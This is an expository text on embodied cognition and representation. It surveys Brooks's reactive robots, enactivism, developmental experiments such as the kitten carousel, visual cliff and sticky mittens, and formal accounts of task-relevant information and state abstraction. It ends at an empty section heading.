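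Merleau-Ponty also relied on Schneider, a soldier with a brain injury who could blow his nose but had trouble pointing to it on request. The neurologist Georg Goldenberg has since questioned whether Schneider's symptoms were genuine. Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues reported better evidence in 1991 from D.F., a patient with brain damage from carbon monoxide. She could not turn a card to match the angle of a slot, but when asked to post the card through the slot, she turned it correctly as she reached.

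D.F.'s case supports Merleau-Ponty's distinction between using a position in action and being able to report it. It doesn't support the stronger idea that skilled action needs no representation, because something in her brain must have carried information about the slot's angle to her hand.

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who had criticized AI since the 1960s, built a theory of expertise on Merleau-Ponty's work. He and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued that beginners follow rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, whereas experts respond directly to the whole situation. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they reported a test in which Julio Kaplan, an International Master at chess, played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan clearly wasn't reasoning his way to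 each move, but he could still have been drawing on a great deal of stored knowledge.

Dreyfus thought experts acted without stored knowledge, whether rules or remembered cases. In his view, experience changes how a situation looks to the expert, who then acts to relieve a felt tension, as a gallery visitor moves to the best distance from a painting without representing that distance as a goal. He used artificial neural networks to show how this might work in a brain, since training changes a network's connections without writing any rules into it. But researchers using probes and interventions have since found that some trained networks carry and use information about the world that nobody wrote in, which complicates his example.

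Levy, in *Embodied savoir-faire*, argues that knowing how to do something typically requires motor representations as well as knowledge of facts. He says these representations have content, which makes them more than tendencies to move. A 1994 experiment by Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi helps explain why someone might think so. People moved a handle towards targets while a motor pushed on their hand with a force that depended on how the hand was moving. At first the force bent their paths, but with practice the paths became nearly straight again. When the experimenters then switched the force off without warning, people's hands veered the opposite way. If people had only learned to stiffen their arms, their hands would have gone straight. They were compensating for the missing force, so their nervous systems must have been predicting it.

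Skill seems to depend on knowing facts too. The amnesic patient Henry Molaison got better at tracing a star in a mirror over three days, without remembering having done it before. Many people take this to show that skill is independent of knowing facts, but Stanley and John Krakauer replied in 2013 that Molaison still needed someone to tell him what the task was each time.

### A robot in three layers

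Mobile robots of the early 1980s typically worked in stages. A program built a model of the surroundings from sensor data, a planner used the model to choose what to do, and the motors carried out the plan. Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) divided the problem by behaviour instead. Each behaviour had its own path from sensors to motors, and he added new behaviours as layers on top of ones that already worked. He called this the *subsumption architecture*. Each layer consists of small machines with a few internal states, which pass simple messages along wires. A higher layer can replace a lower layer's signals with its own, but if the higher layer fails, the lower one keeps working.

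Brooks's first robot of this kind, Allen, had twelve sonar sensors, which measured distance by echo. Its bottom layer kept it from hitting things. It treated each echo as a push away from the object, and the push was stronger the closer the object was. If sensor $i$ points in direction $\mathbf{u}_i$ and measures distance $d_i$, the total push is, up to a constant,

$$\mathbf{F} = -\sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{\mathbf{u}_i}{d_i^{2}}.$$

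When this was large enough, Allen moved in the direction of $\mathbf{F}$. A separate reflex stopped it if something was directly ahead. With only this layer running, Allen stayed put in an empty room and retreated when anyone came near.

The second layer made Allen wander without bumping into the furniture. About every ten seconds, the layer chose a random heading, added the push $\mathbf{F}$ to it, and sent the result to the motors in place of the bottom layer's command.

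The third layer made Allen explore. It used the sonar to pick out a distant place and replaced the random heading with one that led there. Allen still veered off course to avoid obstacles, so this layer tracked how far the robot had actually travelled and adjusted the heading.

No part of Allen contained a description of the chair or a planned route, though an observer could easily think it had decided to cross the room and planned its way round the chair. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), Brooks concluded that explicit models of the world hinder simple intelligent behaviour, and that a robot does better to use the world as its own model by sensing it again whenever it needs to. He also expected reasoning and language to be fairly simple to add once robots could move about and react well, because insects took far longer to evolve than people did from apes.

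The title "Intelligence without Representation" overstates Brooks's position. Jordanous (2020), in a history of the same name, quotes his later complaint that critics had misread him. Brooks wrote that he had rejected AI's traditional models and explicit goals but allowed "representations which are partial models of the world". His robot Allen had at least a little of this, since its third layer kept information about how far the robot had gone and used it to steer.

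Brooks's student Jonathan Connell built a more ambitious robot, Herbert, to collect empty drinks cans from MIT offices. Its parts coordinated largely through their effects on the world. When the wheels stopped in front of a can, the arm detected this and began to reach. When the can broke a beam of light between the fingers, the hand closed. But there is no record of Herbert completing the whole job without a fault, and by 1998 no other robot of this type had matched it. Engineers also found that a small change to a lower layer could upset everything above it, because higher layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones. Dreyfus, who had welcomed the approach, complained in 2007 that the robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings and did not learn.

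### Where reacting runs out

Brooks's paper appeared in the same issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* as a reply by the cognitive scientist David Kirsh, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991). Kirsh agreed that creatures can do a surprising amount by looking in the right place at the right time. People solve jigsaw puzzles this way. When several pieces look as if they might fit a gap, trying one shows which bump or corner matters. Solvers don't need to think ahead, because a correctly placed piece never makes a later one impossible to place.

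This works only when the cues can be sensed and mistakes can be undone. Making tea for guests requires more, because the host has to work out how many cups to fetch and how to arrange them so that everything fits on the tray and stays there on the way to the parlour. Kirsh also listed tasks that involve predicting other people, preparing for events out of sight, taking advice, solving problems and being creative.

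He thought the important question was about concepts rather than representations in general. The wires in Brooks's robots carried signals that varied with features of the world, and if this is enough for representation, Brooks had already accepted representations. A creature with concepts can also recognise that several objects share a property, consider whether another object has it too, and combine the idea of that property with other ideas.

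A robot that finds drinks cans by looking for a red streak and a shiny circle has no knowledge it can apply to a coffee cup. A creature that represented both as things to grasp might apply what it already knew about cans. Kirsh found a similar weakness in how such robots would choose between goals. A robot could get a snack from the fridge by acting on whichever need was strongest, such as hunger or thirst. But it would struggle to choose between an unappetising breakfast now and a voucher for a five-course lunch, because that requires weighing taste, comfort and diet.

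A defender of Brooks could add a special rule for every such case. Kirsh answered that the number of rules would become enormous, and that the designer would have to use concepts to write them. This is a strong practical argument, but it doesn't prove that no system could manage without concepts. Kirsh acknowledged this when he wrote that concepts are either necessary for some processes or make them simpler to compute. A proof would need precise assumptions about the agent and its tasks. Researchers have since proved that, under some such assumptions, general agents must encode a world model.

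### Absent and abstract things

In *Doing without Representing?* (1994), Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio tried to say more exactly which tasks need representations. They called a problem "representation-hungry" if it involves something absent, imaginary or merely possible, or if it requires a creature to treat things as alike when they have little physically in common. Planning next week's dinner meets the first condition because the dinner doesn't exist yet and can't affect anyone's senses. Picking out the valuable objects in a room meets the second because a stamp, a violin and a cheque may all be valuable, but they don't share a shape or colour that a simple detector could respond to.

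Their argument explains why Brooks's robots succeeded where they did. Walls and cans are present, so a robot can sense them whenever it needs to. The argument also applies to animals simpler than people. The desert ant's running total gives the direction of a nest the ant cannot see, so keeping track of an absent target doesn't require language or anything like human thought.

Anti-representationalists have questioned how this argument divides the cases. In *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, Degenaar and Myin (2014) argue that thinking about absent and abstract things cannot settle the dispute, because whether it requires representations depends on whether more basic kinds of cognition do. They are right that absence alone proves little. A sunburnt arm is still red after sunset, but it doesn't represent the sun. The ant's running total is a better case because it also guides what the ant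 does. That makes it a representation on the looser definition, whatever the right account of human planning is.

### Representations made for acting

Clark's view lies between Brooks's and the traditional one. In *Being There* (1997), he argued that many internal states are *action-oriented representations*, which both describe a situation and prescribe a response to it. This is close to Millikan's account of the hen's food call. One of Clark's examples was Toto, a robot that Maja Matarić built in Brooks's laboratory around 1990.

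The robot Toto wandered around an office following walls. When its sonar and compass gave a steady pattern of readings, such as a wall on the right while heading north, it assigned this landmark to a small module and linked it to the module for the previous landmark. To send Toto to a landmark, someone activated the matching module, which sent out a signal that spread from neighbour to neighbour. When the signal reached the module for Toto's current position, that module steered the robot towards the neighbour the signal had come from. The modules that made up the map also did the steering, so Toto needed no separate planner.

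So Toto could travel to places it couldn't sense, which Allen could do only in a very limited way, and it didn't need a detailed model of the office. The information it stored was closely tied to its body and its job, so its record of a corridor would be of little use to an architect or to a robot with different sensors.

This version of the task-relativity claim is more plausible than the idea that there are no representations at all. It also suggests that the claim should weaken as a creature has more uses for the same fact. Tying a fact directly to an action can save effort when the fact has only one use, but a creature with many uses for it will probably do better to store it in a form that doesn't favour any of them.

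### Enactivism

*The Embodied Mind* (1991), by the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, goes further than Clark. The three argued that perception consists in action guided by the senses, and that repeated patterns of sensing and moving give rise to the structures of thought. They called this approach *enactive*, a label that Richard Sutton's recent AI programme shares. They also held that a creature and its world shape each other, partly through evolution, and denied that the mind's job is to recover the features of a world that was already there.

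Varela, Thompson and Rosch used colour as their main example. How a surface looks depends on its surroundings as well as on the light it sends to the eye, and species differ in how they see colour. Most people have three types of colour receptor, while many birds have four, so a bird may distinguish between surfaces that look identical to us. They concluded that colours neither simply exist in the world independently of perceivers nor are projected by the brain.

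They made a similar point with Bittorio, a simulated ring of cells that drifts through a random soup of zeros and ones. Each cell follows a simple rule based on its own state and its neighbours' states, and bumping into the soup can change a cell's state. Under one such rule, Bittorio's pattern changes after a sequence with an odd number of bumps but not after one with an even number, although nobody programmed it to recognise odd numbers. They described Bittorio as picking out a domain of significance from a meaningless background.

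Both examples support the idea that a creature's structure determines which differences matter to it, but they don't really show that it creates those differences. The soup contains odd and even sequences even without Bittorio, and surfaces reflect ultraviolet light even when no bird is looking. Von Uexküll's tick had already illustrated this kind of selection. The book mainly adds the claim that the selecting structures come from a history of acting, which experiments can test.

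Varela, Thompson and Rosch accepted the word "representation" in a weak sense, in which a map represents a landscape, but objected to the stronger theory that thinking consists in building internal copies of an independent world. Brooks and Clark also accepted some forms of representation, and only restricted what representations contain or how much they explain.

In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argued that basic minds, which include most animal minds and much of human perception, have no content, meaning that nothing in them is true or false, accurate or inaccurate. A tree's rings vary with its age, but they don't represent that age correctly or incorrectly. Hutto and Myin thought that brain states carry information only by varying with other things in this way, and that nobody had explained how such variation could produce content. In their view, content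 begins with language and shared social practices.

An obvious reply is that animals make mistakes. When the displaced ant searches in the wrong place, it seems to be acting on a false representation. Ruth Millikan and others explain such errors by biological function. On their account, the function of the ant's running total is to match the way home, and the total is wrong when it doesn't match. Hutto and Myin accept that evolution can direct an animal's responses towards particular things, but they think a response can fail without anything inside the animal being false.

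They can therefore accept every measurement of what the ant's running total tracks and how it steers the ant. They disagree with Clark about whether tracking and steering are enough for content, so a probe or an intervention that found such a state would count against Brooks's stronger statements but not against theirs.

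## Whether acting must come before perceiving: experiments since 1963

Enactivists often support their view with an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. *Rediscovering Richard Held* recounts that kittens were paired on a kind of carousel, where one walked and the other was carried, and that only the walkers learned to avoid a drop. If they learned this because they moved themselves, the practice-first claim is true of at least one kind of seeing.

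Held got the idea from experiments with adults wearing prisms. A prism that shifts the view sideways makes people miss when they reach for something. In 1958 he and Hein had people watch one of their hands through such a prism while they moved the hand, while an experimenter moved it for them, or while it lay still. Only the people who moved their own hand learned to correct the error. Held later found the same difference between people who walked around wearing prisms and people pushed in a wheelchair. Steering the wheelchair themselves didn't help.

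### The kitten carousel

Held and Hein used ten pairs of kittens. Eight pairs lived in the dark until the active kitten was strong enough to pull its partner, at eight to twelve weeks old. The other two pairs had already spent some time in the light each day, in holders that stopped them from walking.

Each pair then spent three hours a day inside a drum with striped walls. A bar turned on a post in the middle, with a kitten at each end. The active kitten wore a harness and could walk round the post or turn on the spot. The passive kitten sat in a small gondola, which chains and pulleys moved to match the active kitten's movements, so both saw much the same stripes. The passive kitten could move its head and legs, but couldn't move itself around the drum. Between sessions the kittens lived in the dark with their mothers and littermates.

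The experimenters regularly lowered each kitten towards the edge of a table, which a normal kitten stretches out its paws to meet just before reaching it. Once the active kitten did this, they tested both it and the passive kitten on the *visual cliff*, a glass-topped table with a patterned surface right under the glass on one side and far below it on the other. The active kittens stepped down on the shallow side every time, while the passive ones chose the two sides about equally often. The passive kittens also failed to stretch out their paws or to blink at an approaching object.

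Their pupils still reacted to light and their eyes followed moving things, so they weren't blind. After two days of running freely in a lit room, they passed the tests they had failed.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz proposed a modest reading of these results, which Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020) discuss in *Where Is the Action in Perception?* The two kittens may have had the same visual experience, but the passive one hadn't yet learned which movements should go with it. A follow-up by Hein and colleagues in 1970 fits this reading well. They covered one eye at a time, so that each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while being carried. The kitten avoided the cliff when the walking eye was open, but not when the other eye was.

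That kitten clearly knew how to avoid a drop, and it wasn't too timid or confused to do so. Its learning was specific to the eye it had practised with. This is good evidence that practice connects sight to movement, but much weaker evidence that a kitten without practice sees no depth at all.

### Movement or attention

Richard Walk, who had invented the visual cliff with Eleanor Gibson, suspected that the carried kittens had failed the cliff test because they were bored. He had already written about attention in *Attentional factors in depth perception* (1979). In 1988 he and two colleagues repeated the carousel experiment with two new groups. Some kittens sat still and watched toy cars race around a track. Others rode in a motorised cart that they could start by lifting their heads, so they controlled the ride but didn't walk. Both groups passed the cliff test. Kittens that had seen as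 much light but had nothing to hold their attention failed.

Walking is therefore not required, but some kind of movement may be. The kittens watching the cars could still move their heads and eyes, and often did. Froese and Ortiz-Garin point out that the kittens may have learned how the view changes with these smaller movements.

Another weakness of Held and Hein's comparison is that the passive kittens were learning something false. When a passive kitten moved its legs, the stripes either stayed still or moved for an unrelated reason, so the kitten was learning that walking has no predictable effect on what it sees. Hein and colleagues found that kittens with this experience later took longer to learn a simple visual response than kittens that had walked from the start.

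Newer experiments on mice have the same problem. In 2017 Alexander Attinger, Bo Wang and Georg Keller put pairs of mice on large balls in front of screens. One mouse's running controlled the display, and its partner saw the same display but couldn't affect it. The visual cortex developed differently in the two. According to *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration*, early experience of seeing the effects of their own movement sets up a circuit that mice later need to learn certain visually guided skills. In *Activity in serotonergic axons in visuomotor areas of cortex*, Yogesh and Keller (2025) make the stronger claim that the visual cortex needs such experience to function normally.

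Keller's group thinks the circuit compares what the mouse sees with what it should see given its running. Their evidence includes a burst of activity when the display stops while the mouse is still running. But Muzzu and Saleem got similar bursts by stopping a moving pattern unrelated to the mouse's running (*Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex*, 2021). Running made the bursts stronger, but they did not depend on a prediction about running. So it is fairly clear that coupling matters for the development of visual cortex, but less clear what the cortex learns from it.

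### Crawling and the fear of heights

Some animals need no practice to avoid a drop. Nautilus reports that chicks less than a day old and day-old goats and lambs kept off the deep side of the visual cliff. Kittens raised in the dark for 27 days had no preference for either side at first, but according to Simply Psychology's *Visual Cliff Experiment (Gibson & Walk, 1960)* they avoided the deep side after about a week in the light.

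Human babies are slower to avoid drops. Before they have much crawling experience, they will go over the edge of a bed or the top of a staircase if nobody stops them. Mothers report that this changes within two to four weeks of the first crawl. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) describes the same change in the laboratory. When experimenters lower younger babies onto the deep side of the cliff, the babies' hearts slow down, a sign of interest, but later their hearts speed up.

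Poor depth perception doesn't explain the early boldness. In one study, six-month-olds who couldn't yet crawl stretched out their arms when an experimenter lowered them toward the shallow side, but not when they were lowered toward the deep side, so they could see the difference and weren't bothered by it. Falls don't explain why babies later become wary either, since babies who have fallen more are hardly any warier.

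In their 1992 paper *Early Experience and Emotional Development*, Joseph Campos, Bennett Bertenthal and Rosanne Kermoian drew on four studies to argue that experience of getting around makes babies wary of heights. Among babies of the same age, those who could crawl were warier, and so were those who had spent time in wheeled walkers. In a single case, a baby with an orthopaedic handicap showed no wariness for as long as he couldn't get around. How long a baby had been crawling also predicted avoidance, whatever age it started.

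All of this evidence was correlational, or close to it, because babies who crawl early may differ in other ways. In *The Epigenesis of Wariness of Heights*, Audun Dahl and colleagues therefore randomly assigned babies who couldn't yet crawl either to learn to drive a small powered cart or to have no cart. The babies who learned to drive became warier of heights than those who had no cart.

Bertenthal and Campos thought the cause was *visual proprioception*, the sense of one's own movement that comes from sight. It can make a person sitting in a stationary train feel that they are moving when the next train pulls out. Researchers measure it by placing babies in a "moving room", whose walls slide while the floor stays still, and recording how far they sway. As babies move around more, they come to rely on the flow of scenery at the edges of their view to keep their balance. At a drop, the nearby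 surfaces that normally supply this flow are missing, so the baby feels unsteady. In Dahl's experiment, the babies who drove carts responded more to the moving walls, and this response statistically accounted for at least part of their greater wariness.

Dahl's experiment shows that driving a cart helps, but because the comparison group didn't ride as passengers, it can't separate the effect of steering from the effect of the scenery that steering produces. Babies spend months riding in prams and in their parents' arms without becoming wary, which suggests that scenery alone isn't enough. But a baby in a pram may be looking at its parent, or asleep. *Do Balance Demands Induce Shifts in Visual Proprioception in Crawling Infants?* suggests that repeated exposure to the link between movement and flow may be what matters, and that steering helps because it makes babies pay attention, an explanation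 much like Walk's for the kittens.

Other researchers have questioned the findings themselves. Nancy Rader and colleagues reported in 1980 that the age at which babies began to crawl predicted their behaviour on the cliff better than how long they had been crawling, which suggests that maturation plays a part. Karen Adolph has questioned whether babies learn to fear heights at all. In 2000 she tested 19 babies, nine and a half months old, who had been sitting for much longer than they had been crawling. They had to lean over an adjustable gap to reach a toy. They judged well which gaps were too wide when they were sitting, but when they were crawling they tried impossible gaps and fell, and an experimenter caught them.

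Adolph's babies seem to have learned what each position allowed them to do, and they had to learn it again for the next one. If they had learned that drops are dangerous, they should have applied this in both positions. Her results support the practice-first claim, but only for affordances, and they suggest that what practice teaches is surprisingly narrow.

### Sticky mittens

Babies usually start to reach for things well at about four or five months. In 2002 Amy Needham, Tracy Barrett and Karen Peterman gave sixteen three-month-olds mittens with Velcro on the palms and toys edged in Velcro, so that a clumsy swipe was enough to pick one up. The babies played with them at home in ten-minute sessions for about two weeks. Afterwards, even without the mittens, they explored toys more than sixteen babies who hadn't had the training.

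Jessica Sommerville, Amanda Woodward and Needham then asked whether the mittens changed how babies understood other people. They tested 30 three-month-olds, half of whom played with the mittens first. Each baby watched a person reach for one of two toys until the baby lost interest. The experimenters then switched the toys' positions. Babies who had already used the mittens looked longer when the person reached to the same place for the new toy than when the person reached to a new place for the old one. They seemed to understand that the person wanted a particular toy. Babies who watched before playing showed no difference.

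Later studies have cast some doubt on this striking evidence for the practice-first claim. Joshua Williams, Daniela Corbetta and Yu Guan found in 2015 that sticky mittens did not make babies better at reaching than mittens without Velcro. In 2022 Gustaf Gredebäck's group at Uppsala published a preregistered study of Swedish babies in which active training did not increase reaching and grasping. The effect is evidently less robust than the early studies suggested, and it may depend on details of the training or on what else the babies do all day.

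Shari Liu, Neon Brooks and Elizabeth Spelke also cast doubt on the explanation. In 2019 they reported five experiments with 152 three-month-olds who had never worn the mittens and couldn't yet reach. When a person reached over a barrier and picked up an object, the babies responded much the same whether or not the barrier was in the way. But when the person's touch made the object light up, the babies looked longer if the reach took a needless detour. So babies who can't yet reach can expect other people to act efficiently, provided they can see clearly what the action achieves. The mittens may help by making it obvious what a reach achieves. If so, babies can learn about reaching from a well-chosen display as well as from practice.

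### What babies expect before they can reach

Spelke has argued since the early 1980s that some knowledge of objects doesn't come from handling them. In 1983 she and Philip Kellman showed four-month-olds a rod moving back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. They repeated this until the babies lost interest. Then they took the block away and showed either a whole rod or two short pieces with a gap. Oxford University Press' *Sensation & Perception, 4e* explains that babies look longer at whatever is new to them. The babies in the study looked longer at the two pieces, so they had apparently taken the original rod to be one object.

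Babies who can't yet crawl can tell whether an object is moving or they are, even when someone else is moving them, though Helmholtz and others thought that this takes long practice. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) tested it by moving babies in a chair while showing them a partly hidden rod. The babies saw the rod as one object when it really moved, even if it moved along with the chair and its image hardly shifted, but not when only the chair moved.

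Renée Baillargeon tested whether babies remember objects they can't see. A screen lay flat on a table and swung up and over like a drawbridge. She then put a box in its way. In one event the screen stopped at the hidden box, and in the other it swung through the space the box should have filled. With Spelke and Stanley Wasserman, she reported in 1985 that five-month-olds looked longer at the second, impossible event. In 1987 she found the same in four-and-a-half-month-olds and in some babies of three and a half months.

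Critics replied that babies had first watched the screen swing all the way over, and that the impossible event repeated this familiar movement. Babies who have not yet lost interest in a display may look longer at what is familiar. This objection is fair for the drawbridge experiment, especially with the youngest babies, but less convincing against the whole body of work, which includes quite different displays.

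Babies' expectations about objects can also be wrong. They expect things to move together if and only if they touch, and they apply this even to shadows. When a ball cast a shadow on a box, babies looked longer when the shadow moved with the ball, as real shadows do, than when it moved with the box. They can hardly have learned this expectation from watching shadows. Babies don't start out with everything an adult knows, either. *Gestalt relations and object perception*, also from Spelke's laboratory, showed that adults use shape and colour to decide where one unfamiliar object ends and another begins. Three-month-olds didn't, and the effect was still weak at nine months.

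A defender of the practice-first claim can point out that looking is also an activity. *Exploratory Behavior in the Development of Perceiving*, by Eleanor Gibson, begins its account of exploration with newborns, who already explore events. Scott Johnson and colleagues found in 2004 that the three-month-olds who saw the rod as a single object were those who looked more at its moving parts. Their eye movements may well have helped them see it that way. But if a glance counts as practice, the claim no longer has much to do with bodies or skill, and it would be hard to find a sighted animal that could be a counterexample.

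### Seeing as a skill

In 2001 the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë proposed that seeing *is* a skill. They called the regular ways in which sensation changes with movement *sensorimotor contingencies*. A plate looks bigger as we walk towards it, its outline changes as we walk around it, and it disappears when we shut our eyes. Sounds follow different rules, and don't change when we shut our eyes. On this theory, seeing is exploring our surroundings while using our mastery of the visual rules. O'Regan and Noë thought that these rules also explain why seeing feels different from hearing.

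Judging distance shows what movement can add. If someone slides their head sideways by $\Delta x$, an object at distance $Z$ shifts in their view by an angle of about

$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{\Delta x}{Z}.$$

When an observer's head moves 10 cm sideways, a cup one metre away shifts by nearly 6° in their view, but a tree ten metres away shifts by only about 0.6°. From the shifts alone, the observer can tell that the tree is ten times as far away as the cup. To work out either distance in metres, they also have to know how far their head moved.

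Other useful facts don't require this. An object of width $W$ fills an angle $\theta \approx W/Z$. If it approaches at a steady speed $v$, that angle grows at the rate $\dot\theta \approx Wv/Z^2$, so

$$\frac{\theta}{\dot\theta} \approx \frac{Z}{v},$$

which is the time left before it arrives. The result is the same whether a ball is flying at the observer or the observer is running at the ball. Johnson and Mason (2002) note that babies respond to this kind of expansion at one month, when they can't approach anything.

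Even when perceiving something requires knowing how one is moving, a passenger can get some of that information from the inner ear. But Mark Wexler showed in 2003 that a person's own command to move also affects what they see. He had adults view moving patterns that could be seen as more than one three-dimensional arrangement. The same pattern looked different depending on whether they moved their own heads or someone else moved them.

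O'Regan and Noë drew support from *sensory substitution*, in which a device turns information for one sense into signals for another. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues described a chair with 400 small vibrators that reproduced the picture from a television camera as a pattern of vibration on a blind person's back. With practice, people could recognise objects and faces. They reportedly came to experience things as in front of them, rather than as a tickling on the back, but only if they controlled the camera themselves.

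This seems to be what the theory predicts, but Froese and Ortiz-Garin noticed a flaw in such comparisons. When people don't control the camera, they lose both control and the regular link between their movements and their sensations, so nobody can tell which loss impairs perception. The two researchers built a box that removed the control but kept the link. Two people sat on opposite sides, each holding a device whose vibration varied in strength with the distance to an object. A bar joined the devices, so when one person slid it, the other's hand moved too. Both had to say which of two objects was wider.

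Across 35 pairs, the active participants were right 70.8% of the time and the passive ones 72.1%, not a significant difference. Some participants had solved the task by counting how long each vibration lasted, so they may not have been perceiving width. The result is still awkward for anyone who thinks control is part of perceiving. The theory's defenders can answer that adults mastered the contingencies long ago and no longer need to move to use them. People who never had the chance to master the relevant movements make a better test.

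### People born without arms

According to *motor simulation* theories, we understand other people's movements by silently running through them in our own motor system. Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak extended a similar idea to language in 2002, finding that people judged a sentence about giving something away more quickly when they responded by moving their hand away from themselves. Seuchter (2020), in *Action-Related Representations*, calls this evidence convincing. But eighteen laboratories, with Kaschak taking part, later repeated the experiment under an agreed plan and found essentially no effect.

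Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested the theory on people who can't simulate the movements. In 2016 they reported eight experiments with five people born with absent or severely shortened arms. The tasks were to recognise, predict and remember what other people did with their arms and hands. Despite some variation between individuals, the five did as well as people with ordinary arms.

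People tend to see a moving arm slightly ahead of where it really is, unless that would put it in an awkward position. Many researchers had taken this pattern as a sign that viewers consult their own motor system, but people born without typical arms showed it too. They must have learned how arms bend by watching other people's.

The experiments show that people can understand a movement very well without ever having been able to make it. Five people is a small group, but a single clear exception is enough to refute a claim that something is *necessary*. The experiments don't refute O'Regan and Noë, because the five could move their eyes and heads and had looked at arms all their lives. They also don't show that practice is useless, since a tennis player may still learn something about a serve that a spectator doesn't.

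### What people born blind know about colour

Someone born blind can't perceive colour through any kind of practice, because touch and movement don't reveal it. John Locke and other philosophers thought such a person could at best memorise a few facts about colour. Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University has tested this claim in detail.

In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny asked 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people to sort and order animals by appearance. The blind and sighted groups largely agreed about size, shape and skin texture, but disagreed most about colour. Blind people seem to work out much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. A bird, for example, probably has feathers. This works less well for colour, because closely related animals can differ in colour. If blind people learned how animals look by remembering what others tell them,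 we would expect more agreement about colour, since sighted people found it the easiest feature to put into words.

A second study, in 2021, tested knowledge of colour facts separately from understanding of colour. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars. They also reasoned in the same way about invented objects on an imaginary island, and gave similar explanations. The blind participants understood that a banana's colour comes from its nature, a stop sign's from its purpose, and a car's from somebody's taste. They can have learned this only through language and reasoning. Language models also acquire some knowledge of colour from words alone.

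Blind people differ from sighted people in how they use knowledge of colour, as well as in lacking the experience of seeing red. In 2007 Andrew Connolly, Lila Gleitman and Sharon Thompson-Schill asked blind and sighted people which fruits and vegetables were most alike. Colour influenced sighted people's answers but not blind people's, even when the blind people knew the colours and could report them. The task-relativity claim would predict this, because colour doesn't help anyone find a ripe tomato by touch.

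### Which abilities need action

The case that action is necessary is strongest when sight is used to control a particular movement. A kitten has to connect what it sees with what its legs do, and a baby has to find out how far it can lean while crawling. Even here, the results from kittens that watched toy cars suggest that walking isn't the only way to learn.

Wariness of heights is weaker evidence that acting must come first. Babies who drive a cart develop it earlier, but nobody has shown that a sufficiently attentive passenger couldn't develop it too, and chicks have it on their first day. Reaching practice probably helps some babies make sense of other people's reaching, though three-month-olds can make some sense of it without practice. A learner doesn't need the corresponding skill to see that a half-hidden rod is one object, to recognise what other people do with their arms, or to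 understand why cars come in more colours than bananas.

One could still defend the practice-first claim by applying it to species. A chick may avoid a drop on its first day because natural selection favored ancestors that avoided falls as they walked. This is plausible, but it changes the claim about individual learners, because they could then start with the results of practice they never did themselves.

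## How much of the world a task requires: formal accounts from 1999 to 2022

The task-relativity claim rules nothing out if its defenders can redefine "need" after each experiment. Mathematicians and computer scientists avoid this by writing the task down first, then working out which differences between situations a system can ignore without doing worse.

### Relevance as information about something else

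A recording of someone speaking contains their words, voice and accent, and perhaps the hum of a fridge. A transcript takes up far less space and keeps every word, but it is useless for recognising who spoke.

In his 1948 theory of information, Claude Shannon measured how much information a message carries and deliberately ignored how useful it is to anyone. Engineers who wanted to compress a signal therefore had to decide for themselves which errors mattered. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) proposed instead to define the relevant information in a signal as the information it provides about a second variable. In a speech recording, for example, the words are relevant if the second variable is the transcript, and the voice is relevant if it is the speaker's identity.

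Let $X$ be the signal, $Y$ the second variable and $T$ a summary of the signal. The *mutual information* $I(T;X)$ is the number of bits that the summary carries about the signal. The best summary is the one that minimises

$$I(T;X) - \beta\, I(T;Y).$$

The first term is the size of the summary, and the second is how much information it preserves about $Y$. The number $\beta$ sets how many bits the summary may grow by to preserve one more bit of information about $Y$.

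Suppose a room has a door that is open or shut, a light that is on or off, and walls that are white or blue. If its eight possible states are equally likely, specifying one takes three bits. If $Y$ is whether the door is open, a summary that records only the door scores $1 - \beta$, and a full record of the room scores $3 - \beta$. The full record is always worse, because two of its bits carry no information about the door. An empty summary scores 0, so recording the door is worthwhile once $\beta$ is above 1.

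Tishby and colleagues also showed which signals the best summary groups together. The probability that signal $x$ gets summary $t$ is

$$p(t \mid x) \propto p(t)\, \exp\!\big(-\beta\, D[\,p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid t)\,]\big),$$

where $D$ measures how much the predictions about $Y$ differ. Two signals with the same implications for $Y$ are treated alike, however different they look or sound.

This makes the task-relativity claim exact, but someone still has to choose $Y$. The method also assumes that the probabilities linking $X$ and $Y$ are already known. It does not model action, although a robot's choices affect which states it will face next.

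### When two states can count as one

*State abstraction* extends the idea to agents. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of treating two views of a room as the same if the dishes are in the same places and equally dirty, even if the wallpaper differs.

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, compared the rules researchers had proposed for merging states. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is an environment in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of what happens next.) Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise five such rules. Three are enough to show the main differences. They use $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards.

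- *Equal dynamics and reward.* Merge two states if every action brings the same immediate reward in both and leads to each group of merged states with the same probability.
- *Equal action values.* Merge $s$ and $s'$ if $Q^*(s,a) = Q^*(s',a)$ for every action $a$.
- *Equal best action.* Merge two states if the same action is best in both.

Researchers call the first kind of merging *bisimulation*. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) gives its formal conditions. Let $p(C \mid s,a)$ be the total probability that action $a$, taken in state $s$, leads to some state in the merged group $C$. Then for every action and every group,

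$$r(s,a) = r(s',a), \qquad p(C \mid s,a) = p(C \mid s',a).$$

The second rule can merge more states than the first, because an action that always leads to a middling outcome may have the same value as one that leads to a good or a bad outcome with equal probability. The third rule can merge still more, because the best action may be the same in two states even if it is worth much more in one of them.

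### A robot in the room

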